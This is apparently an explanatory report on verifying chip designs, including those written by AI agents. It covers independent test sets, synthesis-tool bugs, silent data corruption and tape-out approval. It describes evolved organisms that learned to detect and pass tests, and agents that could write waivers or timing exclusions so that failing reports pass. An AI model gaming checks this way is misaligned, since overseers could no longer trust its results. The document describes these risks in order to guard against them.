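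Fresh random inputs help but are not a complete solution. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His software tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and some organisms evolved to perform them only part of the time. This gave them a fair chance of passing the test and reproducing faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem only when he stopped relying on the separate test and tracked how fast each line of organisms reproduced in the main environment.

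A complete formal proof holds up better under repeated attempts, because a design that violates the assertion can't pass by luck. But an agent allowed many attempts can still find behaviour that no assertion forbids.

For simulation, a team can let the agent debug against one set of tests, choose among its designs with a second, and keep a third for the final decision. Somebody who hasn't seen the design should write the third set, and the results should go to the people making that decision, not to the agent. If the design fails and the team uses the failure to repair it, those tests become part of the debugging set, and somebody has to write new ones before the next final decision.

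## From passed checks to working hardware

A design can pass every software check, including tests its designer never saw, and still fail as a product. The tools that ran the checks may have bugs, the models they use may be inaccurate, and the factory may introduce defects. Engineers reduce these risks by checking one tool against another and then running the design on real hardware.

### Bugs in the design tools

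A synthesis tool can turn correct RTL into a wrong netlist. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, looked for such errors with Verismith, a program that generates random but valid Verilog, runs a synthesis tool on it, and uses an equivalence checker to compare the netlist with the original. When the two differ, Verismith shortens the Verilog as far as it can while keeping the error, so that a person can see the cause. Slides from Herklotz and Wickerson (2019) show this loop repeating 50,000 times.

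Herklotz and Wickerson tested the open-source tool Yosys and the commercial tools Vivado, XST and Quartus Prime. All except Quartus Prime produced netlists that didn't match the design. Vivado and a development version of Yosys also crashed on valid input. The researchers reported 11 bugs, and the developers had fixed six by the time the paper came out.

Those versions are now old, but researchers keep finding bugs in newer ones. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, tested Yosys, Vivado and Quartus and reported 15 bugs within five months, nine of them confirmed as new. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers*, add parts to a design that should not change its behavior, such as a copy of a state that the circuit can enter only when a certain signal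 is on. They keep that signal off, so any difference in behavior between the original and modified designs points to a bug in the tool. In three months they found 16 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 12 and fixed six.

One of the 16 made Vivado crash, which an engineer would at least notice. A wrong netlist is more dangerous because the tool reports success. Zhang and colleagues point out that engineers may blame their own design if the hardware later fails.

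Randomly generated Verilog is stranger than most human-written code, so these counts don't show how often tool bugs affect ordinary projects. AI agents may run into these bugs more often, because a search through thousands of circuits could keep one that looks smaller and faster only because a tool wrongly deleted some of its logic.

An equivalence check catches this kind of error unless the checker has the same bug. For example, Verilog treats a comparison as unsigned if either number is unsigned. An 8-bit −1 then counts as 255, so "−1 is less than 1" is false. Suppose a bug in a synthesis tool makes it build a signed comparison instead. If the equivalence checker uses the same code to interpret Verilog, it has the same bug and reports a match. A checker with separately written code would probably report a difference. A proof certificate wouldn't reveal the bug, because it covers the formula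 and not the translation from Verilog.

Two products sold under different brand names can share a component, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers working separately can make related mistakes. Still, a second tool is usually cheap compared with a new set of masks.

Place-and-route tools have had less scrutiny. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson, in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, point out that these tools run after most verification has finished and that their output is too complicated to inspect by hand. They knew of no earlier work that directly tested whether such tools work correctly. For a manufactured chip, layout-versus-schematic checking can catch wiring mistakes made by these tools, and the checking software should preferably come from a different developer.

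### Prototypes on programmable chips

Before paying for masks, a team can load its RTL onto one or more FPGAs and run it as real hardware. The main advantage over simulation is speed. Suppose a processor counts clock ticks in a 32-bit register, and a bug appears only when the register returns to zero after about 4.3 billion ticks. An FPGA prototype running at 10 MHz reaches that point in about seven minutes. A simulator running at three cycles a second, the speed of Intel's full-chip simulations of the Core i7, would need 45 years.

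Siemens (2026) claims that its FPGA system, running NVIDIA designs, captured trillions of cycles within days. The German version of its announcement says that simulators and emulators (special-purpose machines that run a design before manufacture) can run at most a few billion cycles in a practical time. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but FPGA prototypes do run faster than simulators and emulators. A prototype can start an operating system, run customers' software for hours and exchange data with real devices, which may behave in ways no testbench author anticipated.

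The prototype is usually built with a different synthesis tool, so it also gives the team a second translation of the RTL. If the prototype and the simulation disagree, one of the tools may be at fault.

An FPGA prototype can't show how fast the final chip will run or how hot it will get, because the FPGA has its own cells, wires and power supply and usually runs the design far below the intended clock rate. Engineers may also have to replace memories and analogue parts with whatever the FPGA offers, which can hide faults in the originals.

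### First silicon

The first manufactured chips let engineers test the design's logic and physics together for the first time. Engineers start the chip, run software on it, and find the highest clock rate it can sustain at various voltages and temperatures. They then compare its speed and power with the predictions. If the chip is much slower than predicted, a bad entry in the gate library may be the cause.

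First silicon also shows how the parts work together under real conditions. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that a product can still fail even if every block is correct, the coverage targets are met and the formal proofs succeed. The cause may be an interaction between parts that different teams checked separately, such as the firmware and the power controls. Finding the cause is harder in silicon than in simulation, because engineers can see only the internal signals that the designers made accessible.

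One working chip is weak evidence about the rest. Suppose the chips' maximum clock rates follow a bell curve around 1.55 GHz, with a standard deviation of 0.05 GHz. At 1.48 GHz, about 8% of the chips will fail, but a single test chip has a 92% chance of working.

If n randomly chosen chips all work, an engineer can be 95% confident that the share of bad chips is below roughly 3/n. With 300 chips, the limit is 1%. To support a limit of 500 bad chips per million, the team would need to test about 6,000 without a failure. Testing only one chip rules out almost nothing, because the exact limit is then 95% (the 3/n approximation only works for larger samples).

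The calculation also assumes that the sample represents later production. Early chips often come from a single batch, so companies may order extra wafers that the factory deliberately makes slow or fast. Thompson's evolved circuit is an extreme case. It relied on the physical properties of one particular chip, so its success there did not show that it would work on others.

### How often first silicon succeeds

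The best-known figures come from a survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group. In the latest edition, 320 participants worked on manufactured chips and 284 on FPGA designs. The 5% success rate covers only the manufactured-chip group, so it represents about 16 people, assuming all 320 answered the question.

| Survey year | First-silicon success | Recruitment, according to Siemens in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
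| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

Siemens changed how it recruited survey participants in the middle of the decline. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company used to find participants through industry lists, including members of its own Verification Academy. From 2024, a commercial provider supplied people who had to show relevant experience. Siemens warns against treating results from before and after the change as exactly comparable, so part of the fall from 24% to 14% may reflect a change in who was surveyed.

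Siemens's documents are inconsistent about when the change happened. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 sample of 597 people came from several industry lists. If so, the break in the series may fall between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the two that Siemens considers most comparable.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest fall. In a random sample of 320 people, chance would usually shift a result of 5% by no more than two or three percentage points. But the participants were not a random sample of the industry. An unusually large number worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The survey also counts people rather than chips, so several participants could have described the same project.

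Missing answers were a smaller problem in 2026 than in 2024. Siemens reports that some questions had many missing answers in 2024, while in 2026 most questions were missing between 0% and 5% of their answers, and none was missing more than about 10%.

Siemens says that the study does not establish that any one factor causes the lower success rate. It says that logic and functional errors remain a major reason for making a chip again, alongside firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing problems. An earlier edition, Siemens' *Part 12* (2022), found that design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws, and that changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications were a common complaint. Nearly half of the small designs, those with under a million gates, had to be made again because of analogue problems.

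Failures may also be rising because companies are making more chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Cadence manager says some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. A Synopsys executive says in the same article that some large chip makers plan for as many as four repeat attempts. A company that budgets for a second version may accept more risk in the first, so a low first-time success rate doesn't always mean that projects went badly.

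The figures for FPGA teams are no better. Of the FPGA participants who answered, 98% reported that at least one non-trivial bug had reached production. Two years earlier, Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gave 87%. FPGA teams have no masks to replace and can often correct a bug by loading a new configuration, which may tempt them to release earlier.

None of these surveys separates AI-written designs from the rest, so they can't show whether AI makes first-silicon success more or less likely.

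### Testing every chip

Once the design works, the factory has to find the chips with manufacturing defects. A common method is the scan test. In test mode, extra wiring links the registers into long chains, so that a testing machine can load any values, run the clock for one tick, and read out the result.

For example, the machine uses scan to load 5 into the three-bit counter from the section on proof, then runs one tick. The counter should return to 0, but if a defect holds the signal "wrap" permanently at 0, the machine reads 6. Without scan, the test would have to run until the counter reached 5, and in a large chip the equivalent state might take millions of ticks to reach.

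The expected values in a production test come from the netlist. If the designer forgot to make the counter wrap, every chip would count from 5 to 6, the expected value would also be 6, and every chip would pass. Production tests can therefore detect chips that don't match the design, but not errors in the design itself.

Factories add system-level tests, in which the chip runs ordinary programs, and may stress chips with high voltage and temperature to expose weak ones. But chip makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, according to Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*.

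### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

A defective chip may crash, which makes the fault obvious. It may also finish a program normally but give a wrong answer, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, where engineers tested hundreds of thousands of machines for such errors. The processors' own error reporting doesn't detect these faults, and tracing one can take months. Silent data corruption can also come from brief disturbances and from design bugs that escaped verification, according to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

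The most detailed figures come from work at Google by Mitra and colleagues, who estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have defects that factory tests miss, including defects that appear only after some use. The industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations.

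The total of 5,000 is uncertain because Google replaces most suspect chips without a full diagnosis. It returns fewer than 10% of them to the manufacturers, choosing the cases that seem most worth studying. In 36% of these, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. Some of those chips may have been healthy, and others may have had a design bug instead of a manufacturing defect. The count of silently corrupting chips is more likely to be too low, because it includes only those that Google's tests expose.

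A faulty chip doesn't fail every time it runs a program, because the result also depends on its voltage, temperature and internal state. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A factory test lasting a few minutes could easily miss such a fault.

Large jobs run into the problem much sooner. If 1,000 chips per million can corrupt data, a job on 10,000 chips would include about ten of them. Google found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours for AI accelerators known to be defective. If all ten chips failed at that rate, the job would produce a wrong result about every four and a half days.

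The next table shows how Google found defective machines on one widely used server platform. Each row counts only machines that the checks above it had missed.

| How Google found the defect | Defective machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine did any work | 479 | 12% |
| Later tests, during idle time or repairs | 1,099 | 29% |
| Monitoring for suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
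| Checks built into important software | 393 | 10% |

Nearly nine in ten turned up after deployment. A smaller customer with less monitoring would probably find fewer of them.

Software can catch some of these errors with little extra computation. When a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B, multiplying the column totals of A by B should give the column totals of the answer. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the answer has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with column totals of 62 and 72. The column totals of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B gives the same totals. If a faulty chip computes 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72, and the software detects the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

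Running a program on two chips and comparing the answers covers more kinds of calculation, but roughly doubles the computing required. It catches a defect in either chip, but not a design bug that both share.

Simulators and proof tools run on the same kinds of servers, so a defective server could in principle cause either one to report a false pass. Repeating the most important checks on a different machine is a simple precaution.

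### AI-designed chips that exist

AI-written RTL has been reaching factories since at least 2023. Researchers at New York University designed a chip called QTcore-C1 by conversing with OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the Verilog. NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* reports that the design won a June 2023 competition held by the chip platform Efabless, and that the prize included manufacturing the chip. The announcement calls it the first chip designed through conversations with a language model, but gives no measurements of its speed, power or error rate.

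A group associated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published stronger evidence that an AI-designed chip works. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), Cheng and colleagues describe a RISC-V processor whose logic their software generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs, without a language model. They had it manufactured, ran Linux on it, and found that it performed comparably to Intel's 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s. Starting an operating system exercises far more of a processor than a short demonstration does, but it still tests only the instructions and data that the system happens to use.

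Google's TPUs are the most widely used chips with AI-designed parts. Google says that AlphaChip placed some of their blocks and that AlphaEvolve changed some of their circuits. The chips are used heavily in Google's data centres, which is good evidence that these contributions didn't break them. But people and ordinary tools designed the rest, and Google has not published measurements of how much the AI's contributions improved or worsened the chips. The same is true of OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator.

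The designs that agents took from a request to a layout are much less proven. Nobody has manufactured VerCore or ChipOmni's processor, and there appear to be no published measurements of any other chip that language-model agents designed from start to finish. Teams that use AI to shape radio components, by contrast, routinely publish measurements of the manufactured parts. A useful report on a digital chip would give the number of samples tested, the share that worked, the voltages and temperatures used, and the programs whose results were compared with a reference model.

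### What aviation and road-vehicle rules require

Safety-critical industries already have rules for deciding how much to trust a design and the tools behind it. Aviation authorities accept DO-254, published in 2000 by the American standards body RTCA, as a way to show that electronic hardware in aircraft meets their requirements. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers electronics in road vehicles.

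DO-254 and ISO 26262 both require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. DO-254 has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. ISO 26262 has four, from A to D, with D the strictest. The ISO 26262 level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it.

No practical set of tests can show that a complex chip is free of design errors, so DO-254 also covers how the team works. The team must write down its requirements, link each one to the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and record changes. At levels A and B, someone other than the designer must verify the result. ISO 26262 also requires more independence as the risk rises. At its strictest level, the safety assessor must be independent of the department responsible for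 the design, including its management and its authority to release the product.

An AI agent that reviews its own work, as Verkor's did with its multiplier, would not serve the purpose of these rules.

The rules on tools are less strict. Under DO-254, a team doesn't have to assess a tool any further if somebody independently checks its output. Otherwise, at the higher levels, the team has to show that the tool is reliable, for instance from its record on earlier projects or through a formal qualification. ISO 26262 bases its requirements on whether a faulty tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and on how likely the rest of the process is to catch the mistake. A tool whose mistakes the process would almost certainly catch needs no qualification.

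A company could apply the same reasoning to an AI that writes RTL, and so avoid having to qualify the language model. Qualifying it would be very difficult because the model may answer the same request differently each time and its developer may replace it within months. But without qualification, all confidence in the RTL would have to come from the checks. If an AI also wrote the assertions or the testbench, the company would need some other way to catch mistakes in those.

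Neither standard appears to have a provision specific to AI-generated circuits, and both are older than the language models that now write such circuits. Newer documents mostly cover other uses of AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI that runs inside a road vehicle, and the American and European aviation authorities' plans for AI concentrate on its use in aircraft and their operation. A chip with AI-written logic but no AI inside it would have to meet the ordinary rules for hardware.

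### Who approves a tape-out

Ordinary commercial chips need no outside approval before manufacture. The company that pays for the masks decides whether to go ahead, usually after the leaders of the logic, verification and layout teams have each approved their part of the design. The factory checks only whether it can make the shapes in the layout.

The companies that sell design agents leave this decision to their customers. In its February announcement, Siemens promises "configurable human oversight at critical decision points", within limits that each customer sets. Siemens's agents work towards RTL approval, which comes well before tape-out. Synopsys also says that people make the crucial approvals. However, a customer can choose light oversight, and a manager who receives hundreds of pages of AI-written results may approve them as quickly as the software reviewers in He and colleagues'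 study approved code.

A clean summary can also leave out decisions that somebody should review. Large chips often reach sign-off with some reported violations, and engineers waive those they consider harmless. If an agent can write waivers or exclude paths from timing analysis, it can turn a failing report into a passing one without changing the chip. The person who approves the tape-out therefore needs a list of every waiver, exclusion and changed constraint, with the reason for each and the name of the person who accepted it. They also need to confirm that the file going to the factory is exactly the one the tools checked, because if an agent moved even one wire afterwards, the reports describe a different layout.
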